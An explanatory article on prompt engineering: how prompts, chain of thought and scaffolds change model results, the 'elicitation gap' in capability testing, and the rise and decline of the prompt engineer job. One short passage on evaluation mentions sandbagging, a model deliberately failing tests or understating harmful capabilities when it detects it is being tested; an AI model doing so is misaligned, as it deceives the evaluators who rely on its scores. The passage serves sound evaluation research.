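# The rise and decline of the prompt engineer, and what it showed about finding out what AI models can do

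## Prompts, latent capability and elicitation

Prompt engineering is the work of writing and revising instructions for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It began around 2020 among hobbyists and researchers with early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, and by 2023 some employers were advertising salaries above $300,000 a year for it. By 2025 the job title was rare and many commentators called it obsolete. AI developers and governments face a related problem when they test a model for dangerous abilities, because what the model appears able to do depends on how the tester asks.

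### How a language model continues a text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words and fragments of words, and GPT-3 had about 51,000 of them, according to notes on the model that the writer Gwern Branwen began in June 2020 and kept updating. Software picks one token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The *prompt* is the text that a person or program supplies at the start. Because the picking usually involves some chance, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

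Developers first train a model to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. The result is called a "base" model, and it has not been trained specifically to answer questions. It continues a prompt the way similar documents in the collection tend to continue, and a bare question might open an exam paper, a forum thread or a joke. In Gwern's example, a tester asks how many eyes a horse has and gets the start of a knock-knock joke. That response reflects how the prompt was written and doesn't show what the model knows about horses. Gwern's remedy was to imagine a document that already contained the wanted text and write its opening. For a simple summary, the prompt could begin with a parent explaining that a second-grader had asked what the passage meant.

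An early user tested this on short stories in a post titled *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. The user kept an invented title and author, changed only the line above them, and collected five stories for each of four versions. When the line announced an award-winning story, GPT-3 wrote of crowds gathering at a dock "like pilgrims at an altar". When it read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", one attempt began "The story of they come from the earth, is a true one." Four of the 24 runs produced no story, only things like a summary or a copyright notice. The user judged quality by eye, knowing which prompt had produced each story, so this is more an illustration than an experiment. But it shows a base model imitating clumsy writing as readily as good writing when the prompt calls for it.

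Most people have only used models that have had *instruction tuning*, further training that makes a model follow plain requests. A developer who builds a product on such a model usually also writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's text. Instruction tuning removed much of the need to disguise a request as the opening of a document, but it did not by itself remove *prompt sensitivity*, which is how much a model's results change when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning.

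### One problem, asked four ways

Researchers have for years used the following word problem to show what a prompt can change. A juggler has 16 balls. Half of them are golf balls, and blue ones make up half of those. The task is to work out the number of blue golf balls, which is 4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out several versions of the problem side by side.

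A plain prompt contains only the question. A model that answers immediately has to do both halvings before it writes its first token, and if it halves only once, it will answer 8.

In *few-shot prompting*, the tester puts a few example questions with answers before the real question. In one common example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he has 11. The examples establish what kind of document the model is continuing and what form its answer should take. If they give only final answers, the model still has to reach its own answer without writing out intermediate steps.

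The tester can instead ask for a *chain of thought*, reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. The examples can include their working, or the prompt can end with "Let's think step by step". In the survey's illustration, the model then writes that there are 8 golf balls, and that half of those, 4, are blue. This helps because each written step becomes part of the text that the model continues. Gwern attributes the benefit to GPT-3's limited computation per token, which may not be enough for a problem with several dependent steps. The effect could be very large. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step", which contains no arithmetic, raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

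With a tool, the model need not calculate at all. In the method of *PAL* (2022) it writes a short program, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it. For the juggler the program might be:

```
balls = 16
golf_balls = balls / 2
blue_golf_balls = golf_balls / 2
```

The model still has to set the problem up correctly. The division is now the interpreter's job.

The *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, sends the program to the interpreter and returns the result. On long tasks the tester sets a *token budget*, the amount of text the model may read and write before the scaffold stops it. Practitioners now speak of *context engineering* for the wider job of choosing everything a model sees at each step, including documents, tools and the history of its own work. They leave some of the wording to a *prompt optimiser*, software that searches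 for a better prompt by scoring candidates on sample tasks.

Any leading model of 2026 will solve the juggler problem, however the prompt is worded. Many of them are *reasoning models*, which developers have trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to reason at length before answering, so they write out the steps without being asked. The set-up still matters on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, which are the tasks that interest safety testers.

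### The elicitation gap

A *latent capability* is something a model can do under conditions that nobody has yet tried. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its capabilities, by prompts, scaffolds, larger budgets or further training. Official definitions are similar. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes experiments that "unlock or enhance" latent abilities after training. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes technical work that enhances a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of what "can likely be attained".

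The *elicitation gap* puts a number on what a test has missed:

**elicitation gap = best score attainable with stated means and effort − score observed**

In symbols, let E be the collection of set-ups that the stated means and effort allow, S(e) the model's score under set-up e, and e₀ the set-up of the original test. Then

G(E) = max { S(e) : e in E } − S(e₀).

The gap can't be calculated until someone specifies E. For example, suppose a model gets the following scores on a test of difficult tasks.

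| Set-up (all numbers invented) | Score | Gain over the row above | What produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 40% | – | – |
| Best of several prompts | 47% | 7 points | Wording |
| The same, with tools and a larger token budget | 60% | 13 points | Scaffold and budget |
| The same, after further training | 66% | 6 points | Training |

If these are the best scores anyone could reach with each set of means, the whole gap is 26 points, of which 7 come from wording, 13 from scaffold and budget, and 6 from training. The gap is 7 points for a tester who may change only the prompt, 20 for a customer who can build scaffolds but cannot retrain the model, and 26 for a thief who has copied the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). It also depends on the starting score. If the developer's first report had used the best prompt, the whole gap would have been 19 points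 with no change in the model.

The sizes of the three parts are less certain than the total because they depend on the order of the steps. If the tester had trained the model first, it might have responded equally well to every prompt, and the tester would then have attributed the 7 points for wording to training.

A prompt can also score higher by chance, without being better worded. If ten prompts each have a true success rate of 40%, and each is tried on its own batch of 100 questions, the best of the ten will score about 47.5% on average. The usual safeguard is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, separates development tasks from test tasks in its elicitation guidelines.

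The part due to training raises a harder problem, because training can teach a model new capabilities as well as bring out existing ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the distinction between "revealed" and "learned" capabilities among the field's open questions. As a rough guide, METR calls a failure "spurious" if a little training, a better scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and if that fix also works on nearly all other tasks. Refusing a task on ethical grounds is a spurious failure in this sense, but reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept is not. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures really fall into these groups. The distinction between revealed and learned capabilities sometimes matters little for judging risk, because someone who steals the weights can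 also train the model.

METR and the Code of Practice give different guidance on what belongs in E. METR aims at the capability that people could reach with "plausible amounts" of enhancement after training, which leaves a good deal to judgement. The Code of Practice requires signatories, at a minimum, to match the elicitation skills of the misusers in the risk scenario they are assessing, and the tools and scaffolds they expect in normal use. This standard is tied to particular people and uses, so it is easier to apply, provided that the company has the right misuser in mind. The same model will have a different gap depending on whether the assumed misuser is an amateur with a chatbot or a well-funded criminal group.

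Two related terms can cause confusion. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses "elicitation gap" for models in much the same sense as above, and coins "publication elicitation gap" for the shortfall as it appears in academic papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", which often runs in the opposite direction, with systems doing well in controlled tests and worse in real use. A model can have both an elicitation gap and an evaluation gap if its test score understates what a determined expert could get from it but overstates its usefulness in an office.

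### Why a success proves more than a failure

A tester can show that a model can do a task by finding one set-up that works. To show that it cannot, they would have to rule out every set-up in E, and nobody could try them all, even if E contained only prompts. The model may therefore still have the capability however many set-ups fail.

Before GPT-3 existed, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that any given prompt yields only a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. They tested BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. Its top answer to "DirectX is developed by" was Intel, but its top answer to "DirectX is created by" was Microsoft, which is correct. A tester who used only the first wording would have recorded the fact as missing. Across 41 kinds of fact, BERT's accuracy was 31.1% with hand-written prompts, 34.1% with the best automatically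 found prompts, and 39.6% when the researchers combined answers from several prompts.

Gwern turned this into a general rule for GPT-3, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Gwern compared it to intelligence testing in children, where nobody does brilliantly by accident but a child who is frightened, bored or annoyed with the examiner can easily do badly. Gwern cited a vocabulary benchmark on which OpenAI's own paper had reported GPT-3 scoring below chance, and better prompts raised the score above 70%. Gwern also cited failures that the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had gathered using AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. The other half stayed unsolved, and the rule gives no way to tell whether a better prompt would have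 helped.

The obvious objection to the idea of latent capability is that a believer can blame every failure on the prompt, so no result could ever count against the model. Specifying the means and effort allowed avoids much of this problem. It may be impossible to prove that a model cannot do a task, but a second team can test the claim that no set-up a skilled team could build in a month gets above 50%, and can refute it with a single better result.

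Successes also need checking, because they are conclusive only when neither chance nor memorization can explain them. A model that guesses at random among four options will get at least one right answer in ten tries 94% of the time. The answer may also have been in its training data. METR tells evaluators to be suspicious when a model has some success on very hard tasks, since it may have guessed luckily, and to look for long passages copied verbatim from known solutions.

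Failures are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence when the attempts were skilled and varied. Even a hundred failures are no evidence if the scaffold cut off the task instructions, a bug METR gives as an example. A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities.

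Safety decisions mostly depend on claims about what a model cannot do, which testing supports least. A developer deciding whether to release a model, for example, wants to know that it cannot help someone build a weapon. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* therefore defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve, but a test gives only a lower bound. Evaluators try to close this gap by adding a *safety margin* to the measured score to allow for capability that testing may have missed. In the invented example, an evaluator who stopped at 60% would have needed a margin of at least 6 points to cover what further training could add, and would have had to choose it without seeing the last row of the table.

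## How prompt engineering became a job, 2020 to 2023

### Examples in place of training

Before GPT-3, a company that wanted a language model to do a particular task usually trained it further on labelled examples of that task, often thousands. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3 with evidence that this further training was sometimes unnecessary. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put examples in the prompt instead, without changing the model's weights.

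"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt held only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one solved example, and a few-shot prompt held as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, accuracy rose from 64.3% with zero-shot prompts to 68.0% with one-shot and 71.2% with few-shot. No earlier system answering from memory had done better, even those trained for the task. On CoQA, which tests a series of questions about a passage, the score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 85.0 with many. Even with examples, GPT-3 still did badly at judging whether one statement follows from another, and on some tests of reading comprehension.

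Nobody knew quite why the examples helped. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from them or only recognised one from its training. If it only recognised the task, the right wording might work as well without examples, and a skilled prompt writer could try to find it.

### Players ask for the steps

OpenAI began letting selected users try GPT-3 in June 2020, and many other people used it through the game AI Dungeon. In July, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a reader's email in the post *GPT-3, etc* (2020). The email described players who typed their own openings into AI Dungeon and talked to GPT-3 about topics unrelated to the game.

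Some users noticed that GPT-3 got further with a problem if a character in a story worked through it aloud. The earliest GPT-3 examples in Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a chronological reading list, are posts on the anonymous message board 4chan, where users had fictional characters such as "the Wise Wolf Holo" reason their way to answers. The directory also lists two Twitter posts from 17 July 2020 by a user called KaryoKleptid, who led GPT-3 through maths problems in dialogue.

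Robertson (2020), in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, described one such session. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, repeatedly taking off the first number and adding it to the sum of the rest. When asked how to do this in two steps, GPT-3 explained the first step wrongly, then corrected itself after a follow-up question. Robertson then used one conversation to pick out the first number and another to keep the running total, and carried the results between them. This worked, with two retries, as long as the numbers were small.

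In the replies to the post, readers raised doubts that apply to much of the early evidence. One pasted in the same opening question and got a very different result. Another suspected that people would share the demonstrations in which the human's contribution was hardest to see. Robertson conceded that finding the prompts "was not trivial" and admitted nearly giving up several times. The hobbyists had found something real, but they had no scores, and a person had guided the model at every step.

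Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried to turn this folklore into a method. They wrote in February 2021 that the techniques had spread mainly through blogs and social media, among AI Dungeon players and people with direct access to GPT-3. They ran a small experiment on translating French to English, scored by overlap with a reference translation. On Curie, one of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered, a prompt in OpenAI's format with no examples scored 18.7, and a ten-example prompt scored 27.9. A prompt that labelled one line "French:" and the next "English:" scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story.

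Their explanation was that GPT-3 could already translate and the prompt needed to make clear that translation was wanted. When OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, GPT-3 often did not translate at all and instead wrote another French sentence. The results mostly fit this explanation, but less neatly than the paper suggests. On a smaller model, Babbage, the labelled format scored 23.5, below the 25.1 scored with the ten examples. OpenAI had also published a score of 38.3 for the apparent equivalent of Curie with 64 examples, higher than any of the new prompts reached.

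The same paper contains a phrase that later became famous in a slightly different form. Reynolds and McDonell suggested following a question with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," but they did not measure its effect. In one of their printed examples, the question defines f(x) as x times x and asks for f(f(3)). GPT-3 wrote out steps but arrived at 27 instead of the correct answer, 81.

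### Eight worked examples, then one sentence

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google measured the effect of putting worked solutions in a prompt, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote out solutions to eight maths word problems by hand and compared this prompt with an ordinary few-shot prompt, whose examples gave only the final answers. Their main test was GSM8K, a collection of word problems that take several steps to solve. Four months later, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step".

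The table gives some of the results, with the TriviaQA scores from 2020 for comparison. PaLM and LaMDA are Google models, and the numbers after their names are their parameter counts in billions. The January 2022 rows use figures from a revision of the paper released a year later.

| First published | Change to the prompt | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Solved examples added | GPT-3 | TriviaQA | 64.3% | 71.2% |
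| January 2022 | Reasoning added to the examples | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| January 2022 | Reasoning added to the examples | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| January 2022 | Reasoning added to the examples | LaMDA 137B | GSM8K | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| January 2022 | Reasoning added to the examples | GPT-3 (6.7B version) | GSM8K | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| May 2022 | One sentence added, no examples | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
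| May 2022 | One sentence added, no examples | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |
| May 2022 | One sentence added, no examples | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The technique did not always help. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and usually did worse than when they answered directly. Large models gained little on one-step problems, which they could mostly solve already. The added sentence also lowered GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions.

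Wei and colleagues also tested some explanations on LaMDA. If the benefit came only from giving the model more computation before it answered, a row of dots in place of the reasoning should have helped too. LaMDA scored 6.4% with the dots, about the same as with no reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. These results suggest that the extra tokens had to contain the reasoning and come before the answer. This qualifies Gwern's explanation based on GPT-3's limited computation per token, but doesn't contradict it.

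The exact wording of the examples in a prompt did not matter very much for arithmetic. Three of the paper's co-authors separately wrote solutions for the same eight examples, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with them. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, still well above the 6.5% LaMDA scored when the examples gave only answers. On other tasks the writer mattered more. When asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one co-author's examples and 71.4% with another's. When the team wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked "despite their best attempts", but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. An employer could read that as proof that prompting is a skill, but one success among three people could also be luck.

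The size of the zero-shot effect also depends on how the researchers asked for the final answer. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their tests twice, once with an answer phrase suited to each task and once with a plain "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with the task-specific phrase but fell slightly with the plain one, from 54.3% to 52.3%. Since 12.7% is far below guessing, the first version of the baseline was probably failing to get a yes or a no out of the model at all. The arithmetic problems mentioned earlier come from a set called MultiArith, where the score still rose from 22.7% to 79.3% with the plain phrase.

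Nor had one sentence made the older craft redundant. With eight worked solutions in the prompt, the same model scored 93.0% on MultiArith.

These papers measured something players had noticed a year and a half earlier, a delay that matters to anyone hoping to learn early what a model can do. Their figures don't apply to what players used in 2020, however, because text-davinci-002 was a later version of GPT-3, with instruction tuning on data up to June 2021, and the players had used a cruder model.

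Companies were probably most struck by how prompting compared with training. The previous best result on GSM8K was 55%, from a GPT-3 that researchers had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. PaLM beat that score with eight examples in its prompt. A person who could write good examples might now save a company a training project.

### Pictures and marketplaces

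Image generators gave prompting a much larger public in 2022, when OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all became available. These tools turned written descriptions into pictures, and their prompts looked different from the ones researchers wrote for language models. *Algorithm Whisperers*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of a Washington Post report, describes them as strings of words and phrases more than sentences, naming an artist, a technique such as oil painting, a style such as Persian architecture, or a piece of equipment such as a 35mm camera. The early models also handled grammar poorly, so someone who asked for a party with no cake might well get a picture with a cake in it.

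People began to sell what they had learned. PromptBase, an online marketplace, had over 700 sellers of prompts by early 2023. Its founder, Ben Stokes, thought good image prompts took deep knowledge of art history and graphic design. Fiverr, a site for freelance work, listed more than 9,000 artists who worked with image models. The Fiverr figure includes people selling pictures as well as people selling prompts, and neither figure measures what the sellers earned.

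### A title for the work

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users within two months. Office workers were now writing prompts daily, which had been a specialist's pastime. In January 2023 Andrej Karpathy, who had been head of AI at Tesla and would soon return to OpenAI, wrote in a widely shared post that "The hottest new programming language is English". Reynolds and McDonell had made much the same claim two years earlier, writing that anyone fluent in a natural language could now be a programmer.

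The Washington Post's report described the methods of Riley Goodside, one of the first people to hold the title of prompt engineer. He worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. He would begin by having GPT-3 play a character who could solve the problem. When it made a mistake, he asked it to explain its reasoning, often over several turns. Both habits would have been familiar to the AI Dungeon players of 2020. Other employers in the report included Boston Children's Hospital and the London law firm Mishcon de Reya.

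Not everyone accepted that prompt engineering was a discipline. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a computational linguist, objected that it couldn't give reliable results when nobody could see how the models worked inside. *Algorithm Whisperers* adds a 2021 finding that some instructions containing nonsense did as well as carefully worded ones. The objection has some force against anyone who claimed to know in advance which words would work, but less against someone who tried many prompts and recorded the scores, which was closer to the job that became famous.

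### One advertisement and its pay

Most of the headlines about pay go back to one job opening at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, in a copy of the advertisement from April 2024, describes the art of instructing models as "a hybrid between programming, instructing, and teaching". The person hired would "discover, test, and document best practices" for customers' tasks, build a searchable library of prompts with a guide to using it, write tutorials, and advise large companies on their prompts. Candidates should "have a creative hacker spirit and love solving puzzles". Anthropic added that the position was "a bit hard to hire for!" because the field was "arguably less than 2 years old".

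Much of this is testing, documentation and customer support, and only part is composing prompts. The librarian who writes Dewey B Strategic, a blog on libraries and the legal profession, took the title literally and argued that librarians were the obvious candidates.

Published accounts disagree about the salary because Anthropic changed the advertisement. The table below shows four versions. The first comes from eFinancialCareers' *The $335k engineering job where you don't write any code*. *Someone with a ‘hacker spirit’ can earn over $300,000* (Thier, 2023), in *Fortune*, quoted the second at length. The third, from July, comes from Dewey B Strategic, and the last from Anthropic's own page.

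| Date | Salary range | Programming required |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $250,000–$335,000 | Basic; able to write small Python programs |
| 9 March 2023 | $175,000–$335,000 | Not reported |
| July 2023 | $250,000–$375,000 | Basic; able to write small Python programs |
| April 2024 | $250,000–$375,000 | A "firm grasp" of Python, and experience with data structures and algorithms |

The top of the salary range was therefore $335,000 in the first months of 2023 and $375,000 from July at the latest. The bottom was $75,000 lower in March than in January, but had gone back up by July. Anthropic may have been open to less experienced applicants for a while, but none of these accounts explains the change.

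Anthropic's requirements changed too. In March, Thier reported, applicants could prove themselves by experimenting with Claude and showing they had obtained "complex behaviors from a series of well crafted prompts". By July Anthropic wanted a project, ideally "a complex and clever prompting architecture" or a systematic evaluation of a model's behaviour, and three to five years of relevant experience. By the following April it required competence in programming. A separate Anthropic vacancy in May 2024, *Research Prompt Engineer*, offered $280,000 to $405,000 for work alongside the researchers who trained the company's models.

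These were the salaries one company, Anthropic, expected to pay, not including shares, which it called "a major component" of the total. They are a poor guide to what prompt engineers earned in general. eFinancialCareers reported in the same article that OpenAI was paying up to $370,000 for research and engineering posts, so $335,000 looks like an ordinary salary for technical staff at a leading AI laboratory. It reflected the employer at least as much as the work. Hospitals and law firms hiring prompt engineers were competing in a different market, and sellers on PromptBase earned no salary.

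### Headlines and courses

Most of the coverage dropped that distinction. The Washington Post, Bloomberg and TIME all reported on the new job in the first half of 2023, and TIME presented Anthropic's vacancy as one that needed no background in computer engineering. An eFinancialCareers headline described a job "where you don't write any code", though the article quoted the requirement for Python. The coverage suggested that a good writer with no technical training could expect $335,000, which Anthropic had never offered. The salary was real, and the first versions of the advertisement asked for very little programming, but even they sought someone who could test software and write small programs.

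People who wanted to become prompt engineers could take a course. *Nobody Remembers the Last Future* (Stetskov, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt University's prompt engineering course was the most popular generative AI course of 2023 on Coursera, the online teaching company. More than 740,000 people had enrolled by October 2026. That total covers more than three years, so it overstates demand in 2023, and it includes everyone who enrolled, whether or not they finished. It is still enormous compared with the handful of job openings that made the news.

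Stetskov, a critic of fashions in the software industry, thinks a practice can become fashionable without anyone lying. Somebody with a following gives it a catchy name, employers write it into policy, vendors relabel their products, and eventually schools offer certificates. His essay relies on chosen examples and doesn't total what anyone earned, so it is more useful for understanding motives than for judging how much people gained. With prompt engineering, a few specialists got well-paid jobs, and Anthropic got a great deal of free publicity for a vacancy it had described as hard to fill. The marketplaces and course providers could profit from anyone who hoped to enter the field, whether or not there were jobs for them. DeepLearning.AI, itself a course provider, was more cautious than most. It warned in *Algorithm Whisperers* that the title might not last, and advised readers who were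 counting on it to learn to code and build models as well.

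## What became of the job, 2023 to 2026

### More searching than hiring

Public interest in the job peaked in April 2023, while headlines about it were still appearing. Searches for prompt engineering jobs on Indeed, a large job site, rose from about 2 per million US searches in January to 144 in April, and later settled at 20 to 30. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce professionals, takes these numbers from the Wall Street Journal, and Stetskov gives the same ones.

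The figures count job seekers' searches on Indeed, so they measure curiosity about the job. Anyone who looked up the title after reading about a $335,000 salary added to the total, whether or not employers were hiring.

Vacancies for prompt engineers were scarce even then. In May 2023, a month after searches peaked, all jobs related to generative AI made up 204 of every million postings on Indeed's US site, or about one in 5,000, according to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *US-based Generative AI Job Postings Up 20% in May*. That figure includes data scientists, software engineers and machine learning engineers, so prompt engineers must have been only a fraction of it, assuming that Indeed's category covered most of their vacancies.

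By contrast, a 2023 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that 7% of organisations adopting AI had already hired prompt engineers, according to Salesforce Ben. Both figures may be right, since a company could answer yes after a single hire, and some respondents may have counted an existing employee who had started writing prompts.

A few journalists had doubts early on. In July 2023, a writer for the technology site SiliconANGLE (2023) looked through job boards and was unimpressed by the openings. CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (2023), published on 1 August, called prompting "already old news", about three months after the World Economic Forum had named prompt engineering the top new job of the year. But PYMNTS's *AI Whisperers*, from mid-2024, cites unnamed "observers" who had seen listings rise tenfold in a year. It doesn't give the number of listings at the start or end of that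 year.

Job seekers remained interested in AI work generally. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, found that searches for AI jobs roughly tripled in the months after ChatGPT's release, levelled off through much of 2023 and the first half of 2024, and then climbed again. By spring 2026 they were 11 times their November 2022 level. Even so, PropertyCasualty360 (2026), an insurance trade site, reports from Indeed's data that searches lagged behind employers' demand in early 2026. In prompt engineering, by contrast, many people seem to have been looking for a job that few employers offered.

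### Seventy-two vacancies

The most careful count of vacancies is in *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025). The researchers collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries on 7 April 2025, searching for the exact title "prompt engineer" and four established ones: data scientist, data engineer, data analyst and machine learning engineer. After removing duplicates, they had 20,662 postings, of which 72 were for prompt engineers.

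The paper's separate counts for the five titles actually add up to 22,608, so one of its figures must be wrong. Either way, prompt engineers make up between 0.3% and 0.4% of the total for those five titles, and their share of all jobs would be far smaller.

Vu and Oppenlaender used only one website and chose only countries with strong technology sectors. Because they matched exact titles, they missed jobs that involved the same work under titles such as "prompt designer" or "AI engineer", as well as jobs that merely asked for prompting as a skill, which were probably much more common. Davis (2025) reports in *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI* that about 3,000 jobs on Indeed in the same month had "prompt engineer" somewhere in the title or description. The two sites aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that most employers who used the phrase were hiring for some other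 position.

Vu and Oppenlaender describe their count as "a likely peak" in demand for the role, though a single day's data cannot show a decline. They reason that by April 2025 language models had become part of everyday work and people still wrote most prompts by hand, while AI agents that could handle long tasks came into common use only late that year. This is a good reason to expect fewer vacancies after 2025, but not to think there were fewer in 2023 or 2024, when models were harder to prompt and the title was more fashionable.

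The researchers used a language model to extract the skills from each advertisement, then grouped similar ones. In the 72 prompt engineer postings, it found "prompt engineering" 47 times, "Python" 33 times, "large language models" 22 times and "natural language processing" 16 times. Judging by the Python count, perhaps half of these employers wanted some programming. Communication and teamwork each made up 21.9% of the soft skills mentioned, while time and project management made up 1.9%.

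Vu and Oppenlaender's conclusion that testing skills matter far more for prompt engineers than for the other four jobs is weaker than it looks. They report that these skills make up 18.7% of technical skills for prompt engineers, against 3.6% for the other jobs, but the group they labelled "Agile & Testing" consists mostly of the phrase "prompt engineering" itself. A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product on real users, came up three times.

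A popular account, which TechSpot attributes to Indeed economist Allison Shrivastava, is that employers had usually folded prompt engineering into roles such as machine learning engineer or automation architect. In the Oulu data, the phrase "prompt engineering" came up 285 times in postings for the four established jobs. That is about four times the number of dedicated vacancies, which fits Shrivastava's account. But it is less than 1.5% of those postings, so in April 2025 employers hiring for these jobs rarely asked for the skill by name. They may have taken it for granted, or the work may have gone to people with other titles.

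### The obituaries of 2025

That same month the Wall Street Journal declared the job "basically obsolete", according to *Forget Prompt Engineering* (Crouse, 2025). Much of the evidence came from a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. The survey asked which new roles their companies were considering adding in the next 12 to 18 months, and prompt engineer came second from last. Companies were more interested in AI trainers, AI data specialists and AI security specialists.

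Korn Ferry, a recruitment and consulting firm, used the same survey in *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* to argue that prompt engineers were now about as much in demand as zeppelin pilots. The job's low place in the survey shows only that companies preferred to hire for other new AI roles. The survey compared those roles at one time, so it does not show how many prompt engineers companies had wanted two years earlier.

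Jared Spataro, a marketing chief at Microsoft, explained the change by saying models could now ask follow-up questions, so users no longer needed someone to phrase requests for them. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells AI assistants to offices and benefits if customers believe anyone can use them. The economy may also have contributed. Crouse mentions cautious hiring in 2025, and Korn Ferry notes that US job openings had fallen below 7.2 million, the lowest since 2020.

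Shrivastava's comments suggest that prompt engineering had never been much of an occupation. She told Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, that it was a good skill to have but "not an entire title". Fore also reports that generative AI terms appeared in three of every 1,000 postings on Indeed. If that is comparable with the May 2023 figure of 204 per million, such postings had become about 15 times as common in two years, while the job title had not become common.

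More exact figures for the decline are in circulation, but none is reliable. Januschewsky (2026), in *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?*, a German-language review of the evidence, found three blogs that put the fall in prompt engineer postings at about 30%, 40% and 79%, but could not check their methods. He advises readers not to trust any single figure, but gives some weight to their agreement on the direction. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the blogs had counted independently, but nobody can tell whether they did.

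A percentage fall also means little without a starting point. If listings had risen tenfold by mid-2024, as PYMNTS's observers said, and then fallen by 79%, there would still have been about twice as many as before the rise. Vacancies probably declined after 2023 or 2024, since most people who follow hiring say they did. But the Oulu count covers only one day, and no one has published the method behind the figures said to cover a longer period.

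### Where companies still hired prompt engineers

AI developers were an exception. Korn Ferry noted that companies that create language models still employed prompt engineers, and in 2026 Anthropic advertised several prompt engineering jobs at higher salaries than in 2023. The table lists these jobs, along with a design job from September that involves much of the same work.

| Anthropic vacancy | Date | Salary | Programming required |
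|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-functional Prompt Engineer | Online by January 2026 | $320,000–$405,000 | At least basic Python |
| Prompt Engineer, Agent Prompts & Evals | 3 February 2026 | $320,000–$405,000 | At least five years of software engineering |
| Prompt Engineer, Claude Code | 21 March 2026 | $320,000–$405,000 | Experienced in Python and TypeScript |
| Product Designer, Evals & Prompts | 4 September 2026 | $305,000–$385,000 | "Production-quality" Python |

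The dates of the last three advertisements in the table come from job boards that copied Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer, Agent Prompts & Evals*, *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code* and *Product Designer, Evals & Prompts* (all 2026). The Claude Code advertisement gives two salary ranges. The table shows the range from the advertisement's text, but the range in the pay line at the bottom starts at $300,000.

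Anthropic's job listing *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code* was for a role working on the company's programming agent. The prompt engineer would be responsible for the system prompts that ship with each new version of the model, and would have to get the product working well with a new model "within days — not weeks". They would also review other teams' changes to prompts, lead the response when the model behaved badly, and write a guide to the quirks of each release. Applicants needed to understand scaffolds and how developers train models.

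Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer, Agent Prompts & Evals* job covers more products. The person hired would write system prompts and instructions for tools, and build evaluations, which test whether a change has helped. An important part of the job is catching "regressions", things a new model or prompt does worse than the old one, before users notice. The person would also teach Anthropic's product engineers to write prompts and build their own first evaluations.

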